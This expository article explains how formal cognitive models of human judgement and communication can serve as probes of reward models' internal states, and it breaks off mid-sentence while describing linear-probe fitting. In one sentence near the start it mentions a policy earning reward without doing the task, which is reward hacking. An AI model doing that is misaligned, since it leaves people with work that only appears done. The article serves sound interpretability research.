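# Using cognitive models as interpretability probes for learned reward models

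## Reward models and the idea of a theory-based probe

A reward model is a neural network that predicts what people value. Given text or behaviour, it outputs a score, or a set of weights used to calculate one. Its main use is training other AI systems. The system being trained, called the policy, writes text or takes an action, the reward model scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its scores. Developers of chat assistants use this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it is hard to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer.

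Cognitive science has formal theories of how people judge, choose and tell one another what they want. Many of these theories include hidden quantities, such as the value a person places on an option, and are precise enough to assign them numbers. A theory-based probe searches for one of these quantities inside a network. The researcher uses the theory to compute the quantity for many inputs, then tests whether the network's activations carry the same information as these computed values, which are called the probe target. The network matches the theory if it has learned a feature that behaves as the theory predicts, and diverges from it if the variable is missing, organised differently, or present but unused.

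### How a reward model works

Writing a reward function by hand takes expert labour, and a careless one can lead a policy to earn reward without doing the task. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey the alternative, which is to infer the reward from demonstrations, from goals or from preferences between options. Comments in ordinary language can serve too. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built a game in which a learner collects coloured shapes and a teacher, who can see what each shape is worth, types remarks such as "I think Yellow is bad". They wrote the teacher's reward for an action *a* in a situation *s* as a weighted sum:

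$$R(s,a) = w^{\top}\phi(s,a)$$

Here φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features are present, and *w* is a list of weights that represent how much the teacher values each feature. A small network takes in the teacher's comment and a count of the features the learner has just collected, and outputs nine numbers that estimate the weights. The learner can then use these estimates to value collections of shapes it has not seen before.

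Most current reward models are much larger and start from a base model, which is a language model that has already learned to predict text. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each layer, and for each token, it holds a list of numbers called a hidden state. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes, developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. This last, linear layer is the reward head. It usually reads the hidden state at the final token, the only position at which a left-to-right model has processed the whole answer. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models from the inside, writes the head as

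$$r(x,y) = w^{\top}h(x,y) + b$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *h* the final hidden state, *w* the head's weight vector and *b* a constant. The weights here apply to the network's own internal numbers, whereas the weights in the shape game apply to colours and shapes that a person can name. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two public reward models that Nadaf examined, *h* has 4,096 entries, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

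The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. To turn choices into scores, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparison that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength *p*, and the probability that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* is *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual training rule from this. If each strength is the exponential of a score, *p* = *e*ʳ, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores:

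$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over all pairs, with *r*_c for the score of the chosen answer and *r*_r for the score of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Suppose a hidden state has three entries, *w* = (0.8, 0.5, 0) and *b* = 0.1. The chosen answer has hidden state (1.0, 2.0, 3.0), so its score is 0.8 + 1.0 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.9. The rejected answer has hidden state (0.5, 0.8, −1.0), so its score is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.9. The difference is 1.0, the predicted probability of the human choice is σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the person had picked the other answer, the loss would have been about 1.31, and training would have changed the weights more, in the head and in the layers beneath it.

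Adding ten points to the scores of both answers would leave the gap between them unchanged, so a single score has no meaning on its own. Different reward models also use different scales. In Nadaf's measurements, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers ranged from 4.5 to 9.4 points in the Skywork model and from 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts scores for 19 objectives and combines them according to the prompt. Both models still picked the right answer in about 94% of a set of test pairs.

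Developers often treat reward models as disposable once the policy is trained. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models deserve study because they are the most direct encoding of human values in AI systems. They used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to value-laden questions, and found large differences between models with similar training. Reward models can evidently learn different values from similar human judgements, which is a reason to examine what produces the scores.

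### Why a psychological variable might be there

A cognitive model, in the sense used by Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, is a set of equations that link what an experimenter can observe, such as stimuli and past outcomes, to what a person does next. One of their examples concerns a player who chooses between slot machines. The player holds an estimated value for each machine and, after each payout, moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards what the machine paid:

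new value = old value + α × (payout − old value)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and α sets the speed of learning. If the estimate is 0.5, the payout is 1 and α is 0.1, then the prediction error is 0.5 and the new estimate is 0.55. A second equation turns values into choices, so the player usually, but not always, picks the machine with the higher value.

Nobody can observe the estimate or the prediction error, but once a researcher has fitted the model to a person's choices, the equations give both for every trial. Neuroscientists then search brain recordings for activity that rises and falls with these values. Wilson and Collins call this latent variable inference. A theory-based probe applies the same procedure to a network's hidden states instead of brain recordings. Networks are more convenient to study because a researcher with access can record and overwrite any internal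 value.

A reward model has one cognitive assumption built in from the start. With two options, the slot-machine choice rule reduces to the logistic function of the difference in value, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with an added setting for how noisy the choices are. Developers put that rule into the loss, so finding that a reward model's scores act like values in a noisy choice would not be a discovery. The rule may also describe people's choices incorrectly. Yu and colleagues describe rival accounts, including one in which people judge a course of action by how far it falls short of the best available. Quantities that don't appear in the loss are more informative probe targets, such as whether a remark is praise or a description, or what a listener concludes by asking why the speaker chose those words (pragmatic inference).

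*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) gives a general reason to expect networks to represent the hidden causes of their training data. Training influences what a network represents, and recovering whatever generated the data helps the network predict it well. The paper describes a formal version of this for some kinds of data, where the best summary of the past for prediction is a probability distribution over the hidden causes. A reward model's training data includes human feedback, which human minds generate. If a person's approval depends on a few hidden quantities, a network that estimates them can predict approval in situations that the training data never covered.

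### Predicting people by other means

A reward model is trained to predict the human choices in its training data, however it arrives at those predictions. People may choose longer answers more often, and a network that measures length will then predict their choices fairly well without representing anything about why they like an answer.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two datasets of human preferences, to compare how it judged a pair when that pair was in the training data and when it was not. They then tried to predict the model's success from 84 annotated features of the answers and facts about the users and conversations. This information accounted for 52% of the variation in one dataset and 38% in the other for pairs outside the training data, and 56% and 63% for pairs inside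 it. In the dataset that mixed answers from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model had written the answer. Compliance with the user's request also made a pair much easier to judge. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger network led to the same conclusions.

These figures are evidence that a reward model can be good without containing good psychology, but they do not show that such a model contains no psychology at all. Much of the variation remains unexplained, and the 84 features include politeness, emotion and types of speech act, all of which are subjects of psychological theories.

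The shape game raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. With live teachers, Sumers and colleagues' network, which had no built-in theory of teaching, earned 35.0% of the best possible score, while a hand-built model that took each comment literally earned 34.7%. Scores this close could arise if the network had learned the literal model's variables, or equally if it had learned word associations that work about as well.

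### Three grades of evidence

Claims that a network contains a theory's variable differ a great deal in how much supports them. It helps to sort the evidence into three grades:

1. The theory fits the outputs. The network's scores or choices follow the pattern that the cognitive model predicts.
2. A researcher can read the variable from the hidden states. Usually this means a linear probe, a simple predictor trained to recover the probe target from the network's internal numbers.
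3. Changing the variable changes the score as the theory predicts. The researcher alters a hidden state on purpose, which is an intervention, and measures what happens to the output.

Showing that a cognitive model fits a reward model's scores is the easiest result to get, but also the easiest to explain away, because several internal mechanisms can produce the same scores. Yu and colleagues note a similar problem in inferring rewards from expert behaviour, where several reward functions can account for the same behaviour equally well.

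Reading a variable from the hidden states rules out some of those mechanisms, but it does not show whether the network uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of methods, lists this as the main weakness of probing, and Ku and colleagues compare it to the position of a neuroscientist who has only recordings of brain activity. In the three-number example above, the third entry was 3.0 for one answer and −1.0 for the other. If that entry tracked politeness, a probe would recover politeness from it perfectly. Yet its weight in the reward head is zero, so changing it would not affect the score, whereas adding 0.4 to the second entry raises the score by 0.2. This arithmetic holds only for the final hidden state. A change at an earlier layer passes through many nonlinear steps before it reaches the head, so its effect has to be measured.

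The components that appear to contribute most to a reward model's score may not be the ones that change it most when altered. Nadaf split the scores of the two public reward models into the contributions of 64 internal components, then replaced each component's activity with its activity from the other answer in the pair and measured how far the score moved. The average rank correlation between apparent contribution and measured effect was −0.256 in the Skywork model and −0.027 in ArmoRM. Each average rests on only three pairs of answers, so the exact values mean little, but none of the six pairs showed a strong positive relation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a compatible result for language models, where a stronger statistical sign that a feature matters need not mean a larger effect when researchers change it.

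According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the effects of interventions depend heavily on the layer, the strength of the change, the prompts and the architecture, and an intervention aimed at one feature can also activate a correlated one. To meet the third grade, the theory must therefore predict the direction in which the score will move, preferably how far, and the cases in which it should stay the same.

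Few studies have reached the third grade inside a reward model. Nadaf calls work on the inner mechanisms of reward models "almost non-existent", and the closest result, in *reward-lens*, meets half of the standard. Adding a direction for agreement, verbosity or hedging to the Skywork model's hidden states changed its score almost linearly, while the same procedure had about a hundredth of the effect in ArmoRM. But those directions came from contrasting examples, and no cognitive theory had predicted how the score should respond. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reviews other approaches, which use attributes researchers define in advance or features an algorithm finds without labels.

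The last three of the seven cases below concern language models that are not reward models. The evidence from these cases is richer, and it is relevant because most reward models begin as language models and may inherit what the base model has learned. It is unclear how much of this survives training on preference pairs, which alters the layers beneath the reward head. A variable that affects a language model's choice of words may have no effect on a reward model's score.

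## Cognitive models of how people convey what they value

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) divides models of human decision-making into two kinds. Forward models predict what a person will do from their beliefs and goals, while inverse models infer those beliefs and goals from what the person did. People make inverse inferences about one another all the time, and psychologists model that ability too. Training a reward model is also an inverse problem, because it involves inferring values from choices.

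### Inferring reward from action

If someone walks past two empty cafés to queue outside a third, an onlooker concludes that the third has better coffee, or that the walker thinks so. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) explains this kind of inference by assuming that people plan fairly efficiently to get what they want, and that observers expect this and infer the goal from the actions.

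The equations are simplest in the version that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use to study teaching by demonstration. The first is a forward model of a person who is doing a task:

$$P_{\text{do}}(a\mid s,R)=\frac{\exp\{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q^*(s,a')/\lambda\}}$$

*R* is the reward function, and *Q*\*(*s*,*a*) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting as well as possible from then on. The number λ sets the noise. Near zero, the person always takes the best action, and at very high values the person acts at random. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to the whole sequence of actions, *j*:

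$$P_{\text{observe}}(R\mid j)\propto P(R)\prod_t P_{\text{do}}(a_t\mid s_t,R)$$

Suppose a person stands in a corridor with a café at the left end and a library at the right. The person loses one point per step, and the observer thinks both destinations equally likely. For someone who wants the café, a step left is worth two points more than a step right, because a wrong step loses one point and undoing it loses another. With λ = 1, someone who wants the café steps left with probability 0.88, and someone who wants the library steps left with probability 0.12. One step left raises the observer's belief that the person wants the café from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. With λ = 4, the person walks more erratically, so each step is weaker evidence and the first raises the belief only to 0.62.

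Baker and colleagues tested the idea with animations of a figure moving through simple mazes. Across three experiments, people judged the figure's goal while it moved, judged it afterwards, or predicted what it would do next. The results supported inverse planning over a simple rule based on the direction of motion, and suggested that observers can attribute goals that change midway or include stops along the route.

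These experiments assumed that the figure knew the whole maze, but real people make mistakes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who picks up a can of anchovies. The shopper may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the shelf. An observer who already knows that the shopper hates anchovies will favour the second explanation, and Bayes' rule includes that knowledge in the prior.

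Researchers can probe for several quantities from this theory, including the value of each available action and the probability of each goal after each step. The noise level provides a stronger test than either. If a story describes the walker as drunk, the same step should change the inferred goal probabilities less. A network that has only learned to associate "left" with "café" would not be expected to show that difference.

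### Showing and doing

Inverse planning assumes that the person acts without any thought for the observer. Teachers behave differently. A cook who wants a beginner to learn about raw chicken may make a point of washing their hands where the beginner can see. Ho and colleagues model a teacher who chooses among demonstrations according to what each would lead an observer to believe:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j\mid R)=\frac{P_{\text{observe}}(R\mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'}P_{\text{observe}}(R\mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

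Suppose two routes to a goal are equally long. An observer would give the true goal a probability of 0.8 after seeing the first route and 0.5 after seeing the second. A person who is only doing the task has no reason to prefer either route. A teacher with α = 1 takes the first with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62, and a more determined teacher with α = 4 takes it with probability ≈ 0.87.

In the first of two experiments, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some were just doing the task and earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others were showing it to a partner, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did after seeing their moves. People who were showing took the more revealing route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were doing. In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid on which some colours of tile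 were safe and others cost points. Those doing the task went straight to the goal. Those showing it took detours over several safe colours, and sometimes walked back and forth across the border between two of them. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers rewards from behaviour by assuming the person is just doing the task, learned the tile values more accurately from these detours than from the direct routes.

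For one of the three goals in the first experiment, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but people who were showing took a swerving path more often, perhaps to make their final approach look deliberate.

This theory adds two variables to look for: how strongly a demonstration indicates the true reward, and whether the demonstrator intends to teach. A researcher could give a network the same sequence of actions twice, once with a sentence saying that the demonstrator is teaching. The theory predicts that the inferred reward will differ between the two cases.

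### Praise and blame as messages

Reward models learn largely from approval and disapproval, so it matters what people mean by them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compare two answers. On the first, praise is something pleasant that the learner will try to get more of. A learner of this kind values an action by the feedback it brings plus the feedback it makes available later:

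$$Q(s_t,a_t)=f_t+\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\gamma f_{t+1}+\gamma^2 f_{t+2}+\dots\right]$$

Here *f* is the feedback at each step, π is a way of behaving, and γ sets how much the learner cares about the future. On the second answer, praise is a message that the action was correct. The learner treats the feedback as evidence about the behaviour the teacher has in mind, π\*, given the history *h* of actions and responses:

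$$P(\pi^*\mid h_t)\propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

The two learners can behave differently after the same feedback. Suppose an owner wants a dog to follow a path into the house, and gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. A dog that takes the feedback as a message learns to walk to the house, but one that maximises feedback can do better by stepping forward and back forever, gaining half a point each time. An owner who expected the dog to maximise feedback would avoid creating such a loop.

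Most people give rewards and punishments that add up to a positive total around a loop. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to respond to the movements of virtual dogs on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, recorded as −1 to +1. Responses along one six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden, totalled +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Most participants thought dogs care about future rewards, since 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days, and 24 of them still gave a positive total for the loop on the last day. The 2019 paper added experiments in which people taught learning algorithms interactively, and found the same strong bias towards communication.

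The evidence against the reinforcement account is stronger than the evidence for any specific version of the communicative account. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 teachers in the 2015 experiment by their pattern of feedback. Seventeen rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones, as the communicative model predicts. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, which neither model predicts. Only one showed a pattern suited to a learner that maximises reward. A separate study, *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, found that people expect a punishment that carries a message but imposes no loss on the recipient to be as effective as one that imposes a loss.

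A probe based on the communicative account would look for the probability that the teacher considers an action correct, and one based on the reinforcement account would look for a running total of praise. In the dog's loop, the total keeps rising even as evidence accumulates that stepping back is wrong. The two quantities could also diverge in a conversation with an assistant. A user who writes "yes, that's the right file" halfway through a task is marking one step as correct, but a network that treated such remarks as reward would score a conversation higher the more of them it contained.

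### Why the speaker chose those words

Words convey more than their literal meaning, because listeners consider what else the speaker could have said. The rational speech act model, which Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, review, describes this reasoning in three layers. At the bottom is an imaginary literal listener, who rules out every state of the world *w* in which the utterance *u* is false:

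$$P_{\text{lit}}(w\mid u)\propto [\![u]\!](w)\,P(w)$$

The double brackets stand for 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The speaker chooses an utterance by how much it would tell the literal listener about the true state:

$$P_S(u\mid w)\propto \exp\{\alpha\log P_{\text{lit}}(w\mid u)\}$$

The number α, called the speaker's optimality, sets how reliably the speaker picks the most informative option. The pragmatic listener then reasons back from the speaker's choice:

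$$P_L(w\mid u)\propto P_S(u\mid w)\,P(w)$$

Suppose a teacher has one of three equally likely tastes: only blue things are good, only squares are good, or both are good. The teacher can say "blue is good", "squares are good" or "both are good". The first sentence is true if only blue is good and also if both are, so the literal listener divides the probability equally between those two tastes:

| Literal listener hears | Only blue | Only squares | Both |
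|---|---|---|---|
| "blue is good" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "squares are good" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "both are good" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker's probabilities come from dividing each column by its total. The column for "only blue" has one entry above zero, so a teacher with that taste always says "blue is good". The column for "both" adds up to 2, which gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5:

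| Speaker says | If only blue | If only squares | If both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue is good" | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "squares are good" | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "both are good" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The pragmatic listener who hears "blue is good" divides each entry in the first row by the row's total, 1.25. The result is 1/1.25 = 0.8 for "only blue" and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 for "both". If a good feature is worth one point, the literal listener expects a red square to be worth 0.5 points and the pragmatic listener expects 0.2, although the teacher never mentioned squares.

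Most of this shift would occur even if the teacher picked at random among true sentences. Such a teacher would say "blue is good" a third of the time when both features are good, and the answer would be 0.75. Changing the available sentences is therefore more informative than looking for the number 0.8. If the teacher cannot say "both are good", the pragmatic answer falls from 0.8 to 0.67, while the literal answer stays at 0.5. A network that represents the theory's variable should show that change when given exactly the same words.

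Goodman and Frank describe experiments in which people divided $100 between possible meanings according to how likely they thought each was. The average bets closely followed the model's predictions. The evidence that people reason through more layers than this is mixed, and in one study only about 15% of participants showed signs of it. The model is better at describing what listeners assume than how speakers behave. Speakers often say more than they need to, such as "glasses and no hat" where "glasses" would do.

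A person or a network may be able to reason about alternatives but fail to generate the right ones. In one study, most five-year-olds accepted that "some of the horses" had jumped a fence when all of them had, even though "some" usually implies "not all." But three-year-olds show signs of drawing similar inferences in games where they can see all the options.

The theory's targets for probing are the two listeners' beliefs and the speaker's utility. Researchers can also change the utility. For example, adding a wish to be kind leads to polite speech.

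### Instructions and descriptions

The speaker in the basic model wants to inform, but people who give advice usually want the listener to do well. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the speaker this second aim instead. In its example, a guide helps a tourist pick mushrooms. As in the shape game, each mushroom's value is a weighted sum of its features, here colour and pattern. The guide can give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red one, or a description, such as that blue is worth −2. The instruction is useful when that mushroom is present, while the description helps with any blue mushroom the tourist finds.

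The guide's choice depends on the horizon *H*, which is the number of choices the tourist will make after hearing the advice:

$$U(u\mid s,w,H)=\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}+\left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}$$

The first term is the reward the tourist can expect from the mushrooms in view, and the second is the average reward over patches neither of them has seen. Suppose an instruction is worth 3 now and 0.5 on average later, and a description is worth 1.8 now and 1.2 later. When *H* = 1, the instruction scores higher, with 3 against 1.8. When *H* = 4, the description scores higher, with 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35 against 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125.

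A listener can reason about this choice as well. Often the listener does not know how far ahead the guide is thinking, so Sumers and colleagues define one who considers every horizon:

$$P_L(w\mid s,u)\propto\sum_H P_S(u\mid w,s,H)\,P(H)\,P(w)$$

An instruction suggests a short horizon, and so should affect the listener's view of other patches less. A description suggests a long one.

The researchers tested the model with 99 participants, who each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 utterances. All but three participants gave both instructions and descriptions, favouring instructions for tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions for those who would visit more. A literal listener earned an average of 0.79 points per future choice from this advice, while a listener who inferred the speaker's horizon earned 0.94. Two listeners who assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91,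 so in this game assuming the wrong horizon reduced earnings but was still better than taking every utterance literally.

The theory failed in one respect. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward should exaggerate, and call spots worth +2 when they are worth +1, if that leads to better choices. Participants regularly chose the true statement instead. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, have a model that leaves room for this. Their speaker mixes two aims, with a weight *m*:

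$$P_S(u\mid\theta,M)=m\,P_{\text{action}}(u\mid\theta,M)+(1-m)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u\mid\theta)$$

The first part favours words that get the listener to choose the right option in the current situation *M*. The second favours words that faithfully describe the speaker's preferences θ. Suppose a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the most expensive. A listener who looked only at the choice might conclude that the traveller likes high prices, but the fact that the traveller didn't call it the expensive one is some evidence against this. The researchers collected 2,568 utterances from a flight-booking game and found that the combined model chose the best flight in new situations 12% more accurately, in relative terms, than models that treated language only as a description of actions.

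Descriptions may also be a good source of training data. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six types of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions. The last two generally produced the best policies across ten environments. But each simulated description included a score averaged from the true rewards, and few people could give such an exact score.

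The probe targets are the feature weights that a listener infers, the speaker's horizon, and the balance between getting something done and describing a preference. Horizon is the easiest to separate from vocabulary because a researcher can keep the instruction the same and vary the stated number of future choices the learner will face.

### The theory of choice inside the loss

The choice rule in the Bradley–Terry loss also has a history in psychology. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed a version for any number of options, in which people choose each option with a probability proportional to its strength. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes an equivalent account based on noise. An annotator has a value for each answer, a random error shifts each value at the moment of judgement, and the annotator picks the answer whose shifted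 value is higher. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the difference between two of them follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

This theory describes one person's choices, but developers usually pool the choices of many people. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these choices, a reward model would have to score A 0.69 points above B, B 0.69 points above C, and C 0.69 points above A, which is impossible. Dong and colleagues prove that a richer internal representation can make this problem worse, because it exposes more disagreements that a single score cannot fit. The score in a reward model may therefore be a compromise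 that matches no annotator's values.

When people compare two short clips of behaviour, the standard approach assumes that they add up the rewards in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes the rival account mentioned earlier, in which they judge each clip by its shortfall from the best possible behaviour, called regret. Where actions have certain outcomes, the formula is:

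$$\text{regret}=V^*(\text{start})-\left[\text{rewards in the clip}+V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\text{regret}_B-\text{regret}_A)$$

*V*\* is the most reward anyone could still earn from a given position. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and both clips start five steps from the goal. In clip A the person takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B two steps away from it. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so a judge who compares these sums picks each clip half the time. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 in clip A and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 in clip B, so a judge who prefers lower regret picks A with probability 0.98.

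According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), regret predicts people's preferences better than the sum of rewards does. If people judge by regret, a developer who assumes they add up rewards will train a network to estimate how good each action is compared with the best one, and then mistake that estimate for reward. The two models make the same predictions when a whole answer counts as a single action, because regret is then the best possible score minus the answer's score, and the best possible score cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. A probe for regret therefore needs material with several steps, such as a long conversation or a worked proof, in which a good beginning can still lead to a poor result.

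Neither theory fully explains human choice. Ho and Griffiths describe a study of more than 10,000 pairs of gambles in which a neural network with no built-in psychological theory predicted people's decisions better than every existing theory. But a model that combined the classic theories did as well as the network and needed far less data. So a network that predicts choices accurately could contain a mixture of several theories, and a probe for only one of them might match it only partially.

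### Reward and value

De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning confuses two things that psychology keeps apart. Reward is how good or bad an experience is in itself. Value also includes what an outcome leads to. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. An algorithm that infers rewards from her behaviour may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when in fact she wants to avoid the flu. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as its own reward plus the difference it makes to everything else the person cares about:

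$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

Suppose having the flu has a reward of −100 for Miriam, and she believes that the vaccine reduces her risk of catching it from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss from flu falls from 10 to 4, so being vaccinated has a value of 6, although its own reward is zero. If she were already immune, its value would also be zero.

An algorithm that misses this link cannot infer that Miriam would also value other protection against the flu. De Font-Reaulx thinks such links explain how people predict one another's wishes in situations that have never arisen. Hardly anyone has had the chance to show that they do not want a scorpion in their bedroom, but others can easily infer this from their wish to stay healthy.

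The criticism applies more to careless uses of inverse planning than to the method in general. The equations above already separate the reward function *R* from the value of an action, *Q*\*, and an observer who knows that vaccines prevent flu can infer the purpose of Miriam's choice. De Font-Reaulx himself suggests adding such knowledge to the algorithms. A reward model trained on pairs of answers does not explicitly separate the two quantities, and its score is closer to what he calls value. A probe could look for both. If the network distinguishes them, adding the information that this year's vaccine does not work should lower the value it assigns to vaccination without changing the negative reward it assigns to flu.

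### Whether annotators have preferences to convey

These models all assume that the person has something definite to convey. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often do not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and psychologists have found that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind.

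The researchers looked for signs of this in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people rated material on a 100-point scale. They counted an annotator's ratings of two very similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. For the median annotator, 56.4% of pairs of similar items in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms had inconsistent ratings. One person rated the same exchange of greetings, beginning with "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

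In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

Some of these figures exaggerate the problem. Across all pairs in PRISM, 19.9% of ratings were inconsistent, far below the median for individual annotators. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning, so an attentive person should have rated them differently. For the three pairs that meant the same, 70.8% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other. Both datasets also use ratings, whereas a reward model usually learns from comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing can be easier than rating, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

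Defenders of current methods can also reply that the Bradley–Terry model already allows for variation in people's choices. If an annotator picks one answer in 75% of contexts, the model treats this as a weak preference, a reward gap of about 1.1 points, which may correctly describe someone who sees merit in both answers. Developers can also give each annotator a separate noise level, or collect enough judgements for errors to cancel. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that errors cancel only if they have no common direction, and the errors in PluriHarms leaned towards leniency. They reject inattention as a full explanation because the problem persists among people who pass attention checks. But they have not shown that removing unstable judgements produces a better reward model, which they call an open question.

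Another possible reply is to change how developers ask people for their preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that developers can bring people's choices closer to the preference model they assume, but this also supports the view that the question helps create the preference.

How much instability matters depends on what annotators are there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three accounts, each with different consequences for how developers should recruit people and use their judgements:

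| Account | What annotators do | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Apply the designers' judgements to new cases | People likely to judge as the designers would | As error |
| Evidence | Help to establish a fact, or what a community thinks | People with relevant knowledge, or a representative sample | As error about a fact, or as information about a divided community |
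| Authority | Decide on behalf of the public | A random or representative sample | As a dispute to settle by a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

An annotator who extends the designers' judgements needs a good idea of what the designers want, but doesn't need a personal preference. In that case the rating of "Hello" is a mistake that the designers can correct, but if it is meant as evidence of the annotator's own values, it is worthless. Under the authority account, a judgement that someone forms on the spot might still count, as an undecided voter's ballot does, but it would be troubling if the result depended on how the question was worded.

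The choice of account also changes what a researcher should look for in a reward model. If annotators were asked which answer best fits company policy, the probe should target their estimate of what the company wants, whereas if they were asked which answer they liked, it should target their own valuation. In the latter case, the target for contested questions should also include the wording they saw.

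## Reading a theory's variable from hidden states

To look for a theory's variable in a network, a researcher trains a linear probe on its hidden states without changing the network.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose the theory is the communicative account of praise, and the network is a reward model for a chat assistant. The researcher collects conversations in which users comment on what the assistant has done. For each conversation, the researcher uses the account's equation to calculate the probe target, *y*, which is the probability that the user considers the latest action correct, given the history of actions and comments. If the theory has free parameters, the researcher should fit them to people's behaviour first, because adjusting them until the probe works would make a match much easier to find.

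The researcher then runs the same conversations through the reward model and records its hidden states. A conversation has many tokens, so the researcher has to choose which positions to use. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists the usual choices as a single position, such as the last token, or an average over all positions. The reward head uses the hidden state at the last token, but information about a comment may be easier to find at the end of that comment.

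A linear probe predicts the target from a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state *h*:

$$\hat{y} = v^{\top}h + c$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights *v* and the constant *c* that minimise

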